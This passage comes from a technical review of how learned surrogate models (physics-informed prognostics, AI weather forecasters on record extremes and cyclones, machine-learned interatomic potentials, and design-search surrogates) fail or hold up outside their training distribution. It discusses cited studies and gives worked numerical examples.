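Some papers claim that a model generalises but do not test it outside its training range. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies of models that detect faults in machines or predict how long parts will last, mostly batteries and bearings. These models combine measurements with physical knowledge, such as laws of crack growth, and their supporters expect that knowledge to help under new conditions.

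Most of the evidence for generalisation came from conditions that the training data already spanned. For example, a bearing model trained at low and high loads might be tested at a load in between. Studies almost never tested models under truly new conditions, and Braun and colleagues consider the claim that the models generalise to them largely unsubstantiated. They do not say how large the majority is.

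Models are also hard to compare when their training data differ. One common method uses a physics-based simulator to create training examples for conditions that nobody has measured. The resulting model often does better in those conditions than a model trained on measurements alone, but its training data already covered them. A fair comparison would give both models the same coverage. Most studies also compare a complex model that includes physics with a much simpler one that does not, and only a minority remove the physics from an otherwise identical model.

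The studies of robustness differed too much to combine. Some added noise to the data, some changed the operating conditions, and one counted false alarms on a single wind turbine with one real fault. An earlier review, *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025), found that researchers typically test these methods on synthetic data or clean laboratory data. Both reviews suggest that researchers in this field rarely run the tests needed to measure a drop in accuracy or a correlation across models, and neither review measures these itself.

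### Matching the benchmark to the decision

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) proposes that a benchmark should state the decision its score is meant to support. It calls a benchmark complete for a decision if any two candidates with the same benchmark results warrant the same action. If two candidates have the same results but one should be accepted and the other rejected, those results alone can't settle the choice, and more information must be collected.

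For the heat exchanger, the decision might be whether to rely on a surrogate at 5.5 metres per second, with a tolerance of 3%. Two surrogates could have identical errors between 4.0 and 5.0 metres per second, while only one stays within the tolerance at 5.5. In that case, the benchmark is incomplete for this decision. Mansouri and Arai want benchmark reports to state what share of cases can be decided from existing evidence and what resources would be needed to decide the rest.

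The main test with real data uses JARVIS, a public database of materials. The benchmark scores predictions of formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The decision is whether a material's band gap, which governs how it conducts electricity, exceeds 1 electronvolt. Decisions based only on the formation-energy predictions of 15 models were wrong for 20.3% of materials. In 50 random divisions of the data, the model with the lowest formation-energy error was never the best for the band-gap decision. Formation energy and band gap are different properties, so the mismatch is much larger than it would be between two ranges of flow speed.

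Mansouri and Arai also tested a cautious rule that accepts a decision only if nearly all similar materials called for the same action, and otherwise obtains the actual band gap. Wrong decisions fell to 0.13%, but the rule decided only 2.5% of the materials from the benchmark evidence, so nearly all of the improvement came from obtaining the actual band gap for the other 97.5%. They estimate that the rule is worthwhile if obtaining one band gap costs less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

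## Forecasts of rare and record-breaking weather

Real weather is sometimes more extreme than anything in a model's training data. Such events can be very destructive, so forecasters need to know whether learned models can predict them. In a controlled experiment, one learned model failed on tropical cyclones stronger than any it had trained on. Studies published in 2026 disagree about how well learned models forecast local records of heat, cold and wind, and much of the disagreement comes from how they score the forecasts.

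### Storms stronger than any in training

For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They trained five FourCastNet networks on each set, starting from different random weights. They tested the networks on 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, which corresponds roughly to Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale.

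| Training set | What it leaves out | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random quarter of the weather states, none with a strong tropical cyclone | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong storms | Every state with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics (roughly Category 3 and above) | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
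| No strong storms in one ocean | The same, but only for the western Pacific or only for the North Atlantic | Storms in that ocean strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

The random set is as large as the set without strong storms, so the failure did not come from having less data.

Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by about 140 kilometres per hour in one day in 2023. Sun and colleagues used each network to forecast the storm from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per training set. With the full and random sets, Lee's central pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all the forecasts, though about a day late. With the set that left out strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days in every forecast. A forecaster relying on those forecasts would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that they were wrong.

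When forecasts started after a storm's central pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken towards the pressures in their training data. Yet they were about as accurate as the other networks on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks. Forecasters therefore could not have used the usual skill scores to tell which networks would miss a Category 5 storm.

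The networks' training data included pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics often reach them. Those storms draw energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Training on strong tropical cyclones in another ocean helped the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones, but training on strong winter storms did not.

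Sun and colleagues also checked whether the failure came from a breach of physical law. Above the air near the surface, a cyclone approximately satisfies

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a measure of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side contains the centrifugal and Coriolis forces that balance it. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts broke this balance whether or not the training data had included strong storms. The imbalance alone therefore cannot explain the failure, since the networks trained on the full set also had it and still forecast strong storms.

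The test is severe because the gap between 988 and 970 hPa is larger than the margin by which many real records are broken. It also covers only FourCastNet, since training other models so many times would take too much computation. Sun and colleagues expect similar results from other models that learn in the same way.

### Twice the previous rainfall in Dubai

A real storm in April 2024 seemed to contradict this result. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100-kilometre-wide box around Dubai reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 millimetres.

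Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examined forecasts of a storm by three learned models. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS (from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, or ECMWF) both predicted peak rainfall above 50 millimetres. Eight days ahead, GraphCast predicted more than 40 millimetres. FuXi predicted the right time and place but a peak below 33 millimetres. ECMWF found that its physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

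The researchers say a model could forecast such an event by extrapolation, learning from weaker storms in the same place, or by translocation, learning from equally strong or stronger storms of the same kind elsewhere. Many storms between 20° and 50° north in the training data had a similar structure and at least as much rain, so translocation was possible. The northward flow of moisture was also unprecedented for Dubai but not for the wider region.

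Further training on altered data also pointed to translocation, as did an analysis of which regions influence the Dubai forecast. The researchers found no evidence of extrapolation. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would have been a more direct test, but they did not do this because it would have taken too much computation.

### The case against learned models on local records

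*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) covers local records worldwide. A value on land counts as a record if it is more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can produce many of these records because it covers many cells and lasts for days.

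One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast from a physics-based model. Across all cases, the learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times, and GraphCast and FuXi also had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in short-range forecasts. The pattern was the same in 2018.

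The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and they predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have an implicit cap near the most extreme value in their training data, which a physics-based model does not have.

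### Why the best single forecast misses records

A growing underestimate can also arise in a model that handles new extremes well. Small differences in today's weather grow, so several outcomes are usually possible, and a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict their average.

Suppose the record at some place is 40 °C. On ten days with identical forecasting information, the temperature reaches 38 °C nine times and 43 °C once. The single forecast with the smallest mean squared error over the ten days is the average, 38.5 °C, which is 4.5 °C too low on the record day. A constant forecast of 43 °C is exactly right on the record day but 5 °C too high on the other nine.

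Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days rewards those that predict records too often, because their false alarms all occur on the days left out. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

The same selection can reverse the ranking of two forecasts that contain identical information. Suppose temperatures vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and a raw forecast has the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.9 with the true values. If both follow a normal distribution, multiplying the raw forecast's departure from average by 0.9 minimises squared error.

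| Forecast | Typical error, all days | Average shortfall, days 15 °C above normal | Typical error on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2.24 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.6 °C |
| Multiplied by 0.9 | 2.18 °C | 2.85 °C | 3.5 °C |

The second forecast is better overall and worse on the hottest days, like the learned models in the comparison with HRES. Its shortfall also grows by 0.19 °C for each extra degree of heat, although nothing caps the forecast. If a forecast were stuck at the old record, its shortfall would grow by a full degree for each extra degree of heat, so how fast the shortfall grows is better evidence of a cap than the growth alone. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average can underestimate by a growing amount when the cases are chosen by their outcome.

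Zhang and colleagues made two further checks to address the forecaster's dilemma. They compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. They also raised and lowered all the forecasts by multiples of their usual spread, and recorded how many real records each model predicted for a given share of false alarms. HRES did better on this check too. The second result is harder to attribute to averaging, because raising the forecasts compensates for predictions that are too moderate.

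### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

A forecast can avoid the choice between 38.5 and 43 °C by giving probabilities. The usual way to score it is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower. H(z) is 1 if the actual temperature was z or lower, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the CRPS of a single-value forecast is the size of its error. To focus on records, researchers integrate only over values above the old record, but still average over all days, including those without a record. The table shows both versions of the score for the ten days above.

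| Forecast on every day | Error on the record day | CRPS, all values | CRPS above 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.5 °C | 4.5 °C | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 43 °C | 0 | 4.50 | 2.70 |
| 90% chance of 38 °C, 10% chance of 43 °C | no single value | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The constant forecast of 43 °C is best on the record day but by far the worst on both versions of the CRPS. The forecast with the correct probabilities has the lowest CRPS in both columns. No other forecast can beat it on average, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating.

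Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used the CRPS to rescore single-value forecasts for 2020. At each grid point, they turned every forecast value into probabilities based on the weather that had followed similar values from the same model. They required only that a higher forecast not lead to lower predicted values. This removes differences such as the factor of 0.9 above and leaves only the information in the forecast.

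On monthly records, GraphCast scored better than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time tested, including wind and rain. The models ranked similarly on ordinary weather and on records, which supports a correlation between overall accuracy and accuracy on extremes.

These scores measure potential accuracy, because Biegert and colleagues derived the probabilities from the same year of weather they used for scoring. When they instead derived the probabilities for Pangu-Weather and HRES from 2018 and 2019, the ranking largely held for the hottest and coldest 1% of values. The gap between potential and achieved accuracy generally widened at more extreme thresholds.

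Their parallel study of 2022 was less favourable to learned models. It started all the models from the same ECMWF data and checked their forecasts against those data. HRES did best on records at short lead times, even by the fairer score, but it did not consistently do best at longer lead times.

### Ensembles against ensembles

Newer learned models produce many possible forecasts instead of an average, so researchers can compare them directly with ECMWF's 50-run physics-based ensemble. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, made this comparison for heat over land in 2022. They tested WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (a later Google model also called FGN). They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with its average and spread statistically corrected,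 because weather services rarely use the raw output.

The middle column below shows the improvement in the Brier score for forecasts of record heat three days ahead. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

| Forecast | Improvement over the raw physics-based ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
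|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction removes most of the complete misses, so many of those misses came from a bias detectable from past errors. The learned models still give better probabilities than the corrected ensemble.

Wessel and colleagues argue that HRES looked better in the study by Zhang and colleagues because a single physical run does not shrink towards the average. This is probably only part of the explanation, because they also report that on record days HRES was above the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases. If HRES were just another ensemble member, this would happen about half the time. The HRES forecasts must have contained extra information about those days, or have run warmer than the ensemble.

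*Beyond the record* extends the comparison to cold and wind, using four learned ensembles. Van Velthoven and colleagues also raised the threshold beyond the old record, in steps based on how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year. The table gives the change in CRPS beyond the threshold, relative to the physics-based ensemble, for forecasts made two days ahead.

| Variable | Threshold at the old record | Threshold two standard deviations beyond it | Cases beyond the higher threshold |
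|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% better | 55–62% better | 28 |
| Cold | 34–41% better | 20–42% better | 203 |
| Wind, three models | 16–19% better | still better | 200 |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | 29% worse | 37% worse | 200 |

GenCast-mini is a small, coarse version of GenCast, so its results do not necessarily apply to the full model. The learned ensembles' advantages shrink with lead time. Ten days ahead, they are only 2 to 10% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat records, and two of them are about 5% worse on the most extreme wind.

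The learned ensembles' large gains on extreme heat came mostly from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble forecast heat beyond the higher threshold about eight times as often as it occurred. In the 28 cases where such heat did occur, three of the four learned ensembles scored worse than the physics-based one. For extreme cold, there were gains even in the cases where it occurred. Across those 203 cases, WeatherNext 2 had an average score of 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the physics-based ensemble.

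Overall accuracy was also a poor guide to accuracy on wind records. Two of the learned ensembles scored about 19% worse than the physics-based one on all wind forecasts two days ahead, but 16% and 19% better on records. Biegert and colleagues instead found stable rankings, perhaps because their method corrects each model's systematic errors before scoring it.

### The choice of reference data

All these studies need a reference for what the weather actually was. The two usual choices, ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis (the state from which each HRES forecast starts), often disagree. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

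The models tend to do best on the reference they learned from. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 were last trained on the operational analysis, and they lose much of their advantage when ERA5 is the reference. An earlier GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble on ERA5 in 2020 but did worst of all on the operational analysis.

This also affects the original dispute. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. On the heat and cold records in ERA5, all three learned models had smaller two-day errors than HRES when errors were measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were measured against the operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues had measured the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, then repeated the test with the operational analysis for all. The learned models' weakness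 on wind is better established, because HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent check. Against these measurements, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at 3.5 days, while WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. But 50 to 52% of station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a grid cell averages over an area, while a station measures one spot. Still, the raw output of either kind of ensemble is not reliable enough to warn of record heat at a particular site.

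### What a global average hides about cyclones

Tropical cyclones cover so little of the globe that they barely affect a global score. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) therefore scored learned ensembles both globally and around cyclones. For storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast's global CRPS was about 1% lower than that of FourCastNet 3, a probabilistic successor to FourCastNet. Around cyclones it was 3 to 5% lower for most of the first nine days of the forecast.

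Even the local CRPS did not show that GenCast underestimated the strongest wind in each storm by more than FourCastNet 3 did during roughly the first six days. The CRPS averages over every point in the region and several variables, so a model can gain more from placing the storm well than it loses from making the peak too weak.

Chalumeau and colleagues scored forecasts of storm position by turning the positions in each ensemble into a map of probability density and reading off the density at the storm's actual position. FGN scored higher than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, and its density at the true position was typically about 2.5 times as high. The score leaves out ensemble members in which the storm never appeared, but this did not favour FGN, because across all 53 storms that year the tracking program found the storm in 79% of FGN's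 forecasts and 66% of the physics-based ones.

FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. But both learned models reproduced the tendency of storms with lower pressure to have stronger winds. The rank correlation between pressure and wind speed was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis.

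The weak winds may come largely from the training data, since ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. It describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also learns from a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event, even though its input data were much coarser than those used by regional models.

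An average over cyclones can also hide differences between types of storm. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted 104 typhoons by track shape and compared Pangu-Weather with HRES.

| Type of track | Typhoons | Pangu-Weather's position error compared with HRES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
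| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |
| Loop | 7 | 32.9% smaller |

Xu and colleagues attribute the failure on sudden turns partly to the small number of such storms in the training data. But looping storms are rarer still, and Pangu-Weather did best on them. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, although seven looping storms are a very small sample.

### Local records and global training data

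Learned ensembles did well on local records even though FourCastNet failed on unseen cyclones, because a global model has trained on similar conditions from other places and seasons. A July temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Seville, and a January record may be an ordinary temperature for April in the same place. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, makes the same point about the Dubai storm.

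Conversely, a weather pattern may be unlike anything in training without setting a local record for temperature, wind or rain. Counting local records is therefore an imprecise way to find cases where a model has to extrapolate.

The 2022 results show that learned models do not always fail when local weather exceeds the historical maximum. The evidence is strongest for temperature, while results for wind depend on the model and the lead time. Both studies of learned ensembles cover the same single year, and Wessel and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out limits on how far the models can extrapolate.

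The only controlled evidence on events stronger than any of their kind in the global training data comes from the FourCastNet experiment, in which the model was trained without strong storms and failed to forecast Category 5 storms. FourCastNet gives a single forecast, so a probabilistic model trained the same way might still give some chance of a Category 5 storm. Testing this would require retraining a model such as GenCast on the reduced data. Wessel and colleagues also suggest testing models on large sets of climate simulations, which contain plausible extremes that have never occurred.

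## Shifts created by long simulations and design searches

The way people use a surrogate can take it outside its training distribution, just as record heat or an unusual storm can for a weather model. In a long simulation, each prediction becomes the next input, so small errors can carry the system into states that never occurred in training. In a design search, an optimiser looks for inputs with a good predicted outcome, so it favours inputs where the surrogate's error makes the outcome look better than it is.

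### How errors build up in repeated prediction

Suppose that a solver G and a surrogate F each advance a system by one step at a time from the same starting state. After some steps the solver has reached state x and the surrogate state y. The gap after the next step satisfies

|F(y) − G(x)| ≤ |F(y) − G(y)| + |G(y) − G(x)|

The first term on the right is the surrogate's new error, and the second is the old gap, which the physics may shrink or amplify. If the new error never exceeds ε and the physics multiplies a gap by at most a in each step, the gap after T steps is at most

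ε × (aᵀ − 1) / (a − 1)

or ε × T if a is exactly 1. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this limit is 0.1 when a = 0.99, 1 when a = 1, and about 2,100 when a = 1.01.

A test score does not give ε, because tests usually measure the one-step error at x, a state that the solver visits, while the formula uses the error at y, a state reached through the surrogate's own predictions. The two errors are similar while y resembles the training data. Once it no longer does, the error at y can grow, which pushes y further from that data.

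Atoms in a liquid move chaotically, so a exceeds 1 and no model can follow a reference simulation atom by atom for long. Researchers usually need only averages, such as the typical distance between atoms or their diffusion rate, and these can be accurate as long as the simulated states stay realistic.

### Accurate forces and collapsing simulations

An interatomic potential models the forces between atoms. It usually predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the force on each atom follows from how that energy changes when the atom moves. The training data mostly come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that is too slow for long simulations. In molecular dynamics, a program moves every atom slightly according to the forces, predicts the forces at the new positions, and repeats this up to millions of times. Each step typically covers about a femtosecond,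 which is a thousandth of a picosecond (ps).

Researchers used to compare these models mainly by their force errors on held-out arrangements of atoms. In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead used nine models to run simulations of four small organic molecules, liquid water, the small peptide alanine dipeptide, and LiPS, a solid that conducts lithium. They recorded how long each simulation lasted before it became unphysical. Simulations of the molecules and the peptide counted as unphysical once a bond differed from its normal length by more than 0.5 ångströms (Å), about a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Simulations of water and LiPS did so once the distribution of distances between atoms had moved too far from the reference.

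The table gives results for six of the models on 64 water molecules, averaged over five simulations of up to 500 ps. Force errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å).

| Model | Force error | Time before failure | Error in oxygen–oxygen distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 ps | 0.22 |
| GemNet-dT | 1.3 | 7 ps | 0.42 |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 ps | 0.27 |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 ps | 0.06 |
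| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 ps | 0.07 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 ps | 0.89 |

GemNet-T has the lowest force error of the nine models, but its simulations collapsed after 25 ps on average. NequIP's force error is twice as large, yet all its simulations ran to the end. SphereNet has the largest force error, and all its simulations also ran to the end but gave the wrong liquid structure, so a stable simulation isn't necessarily accurate. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between force error and survival time is about 0.3, so if anything, models with larger force errors lasted slightly longer.

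Force error predicted simulation performance better for some systems. NequIP had the lowest force error on all four small molecules and completed every simulation of them. On LiPS, where most models completed their simulations, those with lower force errors mostly gave better estimates of how fast lithium moves. But on naphthalene, one of the small molecules, SphereNet lasted 6 of 300 ps with a force error of 1.5 meV/Å, while DeepPot-SE lasted 246 ps with an error of 13.4 meV/Å.

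Collapses usually came very soon after the forces on a few atoms first became extreme. A rough calculation shows why the test error does not predict this. In 25 ps, GemNet-T predicts the forces on 192 atoms 25,000 times, or 4.8 million forces per collapse. The test set contains 10,000 arrangements, or 1.9 million forces. If a single bad force in 4.8 million can start a collapse, the test set probably contains none. Even one bad force with an error of 1,000 meV/Å would raise the average test error by only 0.0005 meV/Å. The calculation treats simulation steps as random draws, but drift can make bad forces more common in a simulation than in the test set.

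*FP-DeErr* (2026) describes the same problem in newer models as dilution. Atoms near their resting positions are easy to predict and make up most of the test data, so the average error can be low even when errors are large on the few atoms that matter most.

The peptide results give more direct evidence that simulations fail where training data are sparse. NequIP completed five of six simulations, and the one that failed started from a shape that was rare in the training data. But more data of the same kind did not always help. GemNet-T and DimeNet remained unstable on water even with 90,000 arrangements for training and validation.

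### Energy conservation and smoothness

GemNet-T derives forces from a predicted energy, while GemNet-dT predicts them directly, which is faster. On the peptide, GemNet-dT had the lower force error but completed none of its six simulations, whereas GemNet-T completed all six.

Models that predict forces directly, rather than deriving them from a predicted energy, can add spurious energy to a simulation. If an atom travels round a closed loop 10 Å long, and the predicted force is always 5 meV/Å too strong in its direction of travel, the atom gains 0.05 eV per lap. After 100 laps it has gained 5 eV, enough to break a carbon–carbon bond. When the forces are derived from a predicted energy, such errors must cancel over the loop because the atom returns to the same potential energy.

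Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, add a second requirement, that the predicted energy vary smoothly. For a standard simulation method with time step Δt and total length T, the drift in energy is at most

C × Δt² + C_N × Δtᴺ × T

Only the second term grows with the length of the simulation. N is the number of times the energy can be differentiated smoothly, and C_N depends on how large those derivatives are. A model with jumps or sharp kinks in its energy can therefore drift even if its average error is tiny.

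The researchers changed one feature at a time in their model, eSEN, and tested whether each version conserved energy in 88 simulations of materials and molecules unlike its training data. The table gives average force errors in meV/Å.

| Version of eSEN | Force error, inorganic materials | Force error, organic molecules | Conserves energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.96 | 6.36 | Yes |
| Predicts forces directly | 43.62 | 10.98 | No |
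| Considers a limited number of neighbouring atoms | 44.11 | 6.52 | No |
| Lacks smoothing at the cut-off distance | 44.69 | 6.33 | No |

The four versions are almost equally accurate on inorganic materials, so nobody could tell from test error which one conserves energy. Limiting the number of neighbours can make the predicted energy jump when atoms move slightly and one neighbour replaces another.

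Fu and colleagues then compared test errors with errors in physical properties. Among models that passed the energy test, those with lower test errors also predicted thermal conductivity and vibrations better. Including models that failed the energy test weakened this relationship. For example, eqV2, which predicts forces directly, had a lower energy error than MACE, which derives them from an energy (0.036 compared with 0.057 electronvolts per atom), but a higher error score for thermal conductivity (1.676 compared with 0.647). The standard eSEN design had the lowest error on both measures, at 0.033 electronvolts per atom and 0.340.

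Thermal conductivity and vibrations depend on how forces change as atoms move, so predicting them tests the model's derivatives. To calculate a vibration, a program shifts an atom slightly and divides the change in force by the distance. eqV2's average error in the highest vibration frequency was 280 kelvin (a unit that can also express frequency) with a shift of 0.01 Å, and fell to 58 kelvin when the shift was 0.2 Å. This is probably because dividing by a distance 20 times as large reduces the effect of inconsistencies between force predictions at nearby positions.

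This qualifies the 2022 finding but does not overturn it, because the new correlations concern properties calculated near the atoms' resting positions, not how long a simulation stays stable. Seven of the nine models in the 2022 study already derived their forces from an energy, including GemNet-T, whose water simulations still collapsed. Shorter time steps did not make GemNet-T more stable. This suggests that it predicted wrong forces in unfamiliar states, although a jump in the predicted energy would also persist with shorter steps.

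### General-purpose models in 2026

Each model in the 2022 study was trained on one system. Newer models train on millions of structures from across the periodic table, and users often apply them without further training. *Dyna-Mat* (Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of these newer models against 17 simulations that used DFT forces at every step. The materials included metals, alloys and molecular crystals, at temperatures from 293 to 1,500 kelvin. The table groups the models by their training data and gives median errors.

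| Training data | Models | Force error (eV/Å) | Pressure error (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One early database | 3 | 0.166 | 0.82 |
| Two databases | 2 | 0.106 | 1.04 |
| Larger and more varied | 7 | 0.063 | 0.82 |
| Several kinds of reference calculation | 3 | 0.054 | 3.40 |

Lower force errors correlated strongly with more accurate distances between atoms and more accurate atomic vibrations. Pressure error had little relation to force error. Gawkowski and colleagues suspect that the pressure data in the training sets are not precise enough. They also caution that newer models tend to be better at everything, which can produce a correlation without one improvement causing another.

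The worst failure came from UMA-M-P1, a model in the group with the lowest force errors. On a platinum-cobalt alloy, its error in the distances between atoms was 21.5%, compared with 12.2% for the worst model in the oldest group. Its pressure error exceeded 1,000%. The simulation used the alloy's measured dimensions, which are far from the equilibrium UMA-M-P1 predicts. A smaller UMA model had the same problem, but its pressures became reasonable when the researchers first adjusted the dimensions to that model's predicted equilibrium. An accurate model can therefore fail because of how a user prepares the input.

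*Dyna-Mat* is also a less severe test of stability than the 2022 study. Its simulations lasted about 20 ps, so a model like GemNet-T, whose water simulations remained stable for 25 ps on average, could have passed. The materials are solids, and force error was already a good guide for the solid LiPS in 2022. *Accuracy and Efficiency Benchmarks of Pretrained Machine Learning Potentials for Molecular Simulations* (2026) uses a harder test, simulating a molecule in water for 100 ps at 400 kelvin because heat exposes instability sooner.

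A comparison of training algorithms also found that accuracy and stability improved together. In *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026), a new algorithm lowered the average force error by 9.9%. In simulations of eight molecules at 2,100 kelvin, the average survival time within a 42 ps window rose from 23.4 to 29.4 ps. The researchers attribute this to better energies for strongly stretched bonds, which broke too easily in models trained with the older algorithm. Those states are far from equilibrium, so the lower average force error may not explain the longer survival times.

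Even a strong correlation may not help a user choose among the best models. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the top scores on Matbench Discovery, the main public ranking, have become tightly clustered. *MLIPAudit* (2025) cites a case in which three models with very similar force errors differed significantly when used to find the resting positions of atoms. In November 2026, *E2Former-V3* (2026) still maintained that average force error does not rank models by their usefulness in simulation, citing Fu and colleagues among others.

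### Why a search finds overrated designs

When a search compares many equally good designs, the one that the surrogate model scores highest is the one it overrates most, and this error tends to grow with the number of designs. Suppose every design has a true score of 0 and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate then overrates the top-scoring design by an average of 1.5 in a search of 10 designs, 3.2 in a search of 1,000 and 4.9 in a search of a million.

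Real designs differ in quality, which reduces the problem. If the true scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the surrogate overrates the winner of 1,000 by about

3.24 × σ² / √(s² + σ²)

| s (true scores) | σ (errors) | Winner's predicted score | Winner's true score | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
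| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

In the second row, half of the winner's predicted score is error, but the design is still much better than average. Halving the errors reduces the overrating by more than two-thirds and leads to a better design. Greater accuracy helps here because the errors are equally large for every design.

That assumption fails when the search can leave the training distribution. Suppose the search also includes ten designs unlike the training data, alongside the 1,000 equally good ones. Their true scores are also 0, but their errors have a standard deviation of 10. The highest error among these ten is about 15 on average, so the search picks one of them about 99% of the time. Errors on test data drawn from the original kind of design would still have a standard deviation of 1.

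In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco and colleagues (2021) try to train a surrogate that does not overestimate unfamiliar designs near the data. They follow the surrogate's gradient from known designs towards designs with higher predicted scores, then train the surrogate to give those designs lower scores.

A design search without such a safeguard does not always exploit the surrogate's errors. *Design-Bench* (2022) compared methods for finding good designs from a fixed dataset, across many fields and under the same assumptions. Simple methods did comparatively well, including one that only follows the surrogate's gradient uphill. The researchers conclude that the field needs careful tuning and common standards.

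A related problem arises in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns to predict how a system such as a robot responds to actions, then uses those predictions to choose actions. Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the model is trained to predict accurately, while the user wants good control, and that prediction accuracy does not necessarily correlate with control performance. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in the survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that predictive accuracy and the quality of the chosen actions are often uncorrelated. This can happen when a model is accurate in states the controller never needs but inaccurate in the few that determine success.

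### Wings and cars checked with a solver

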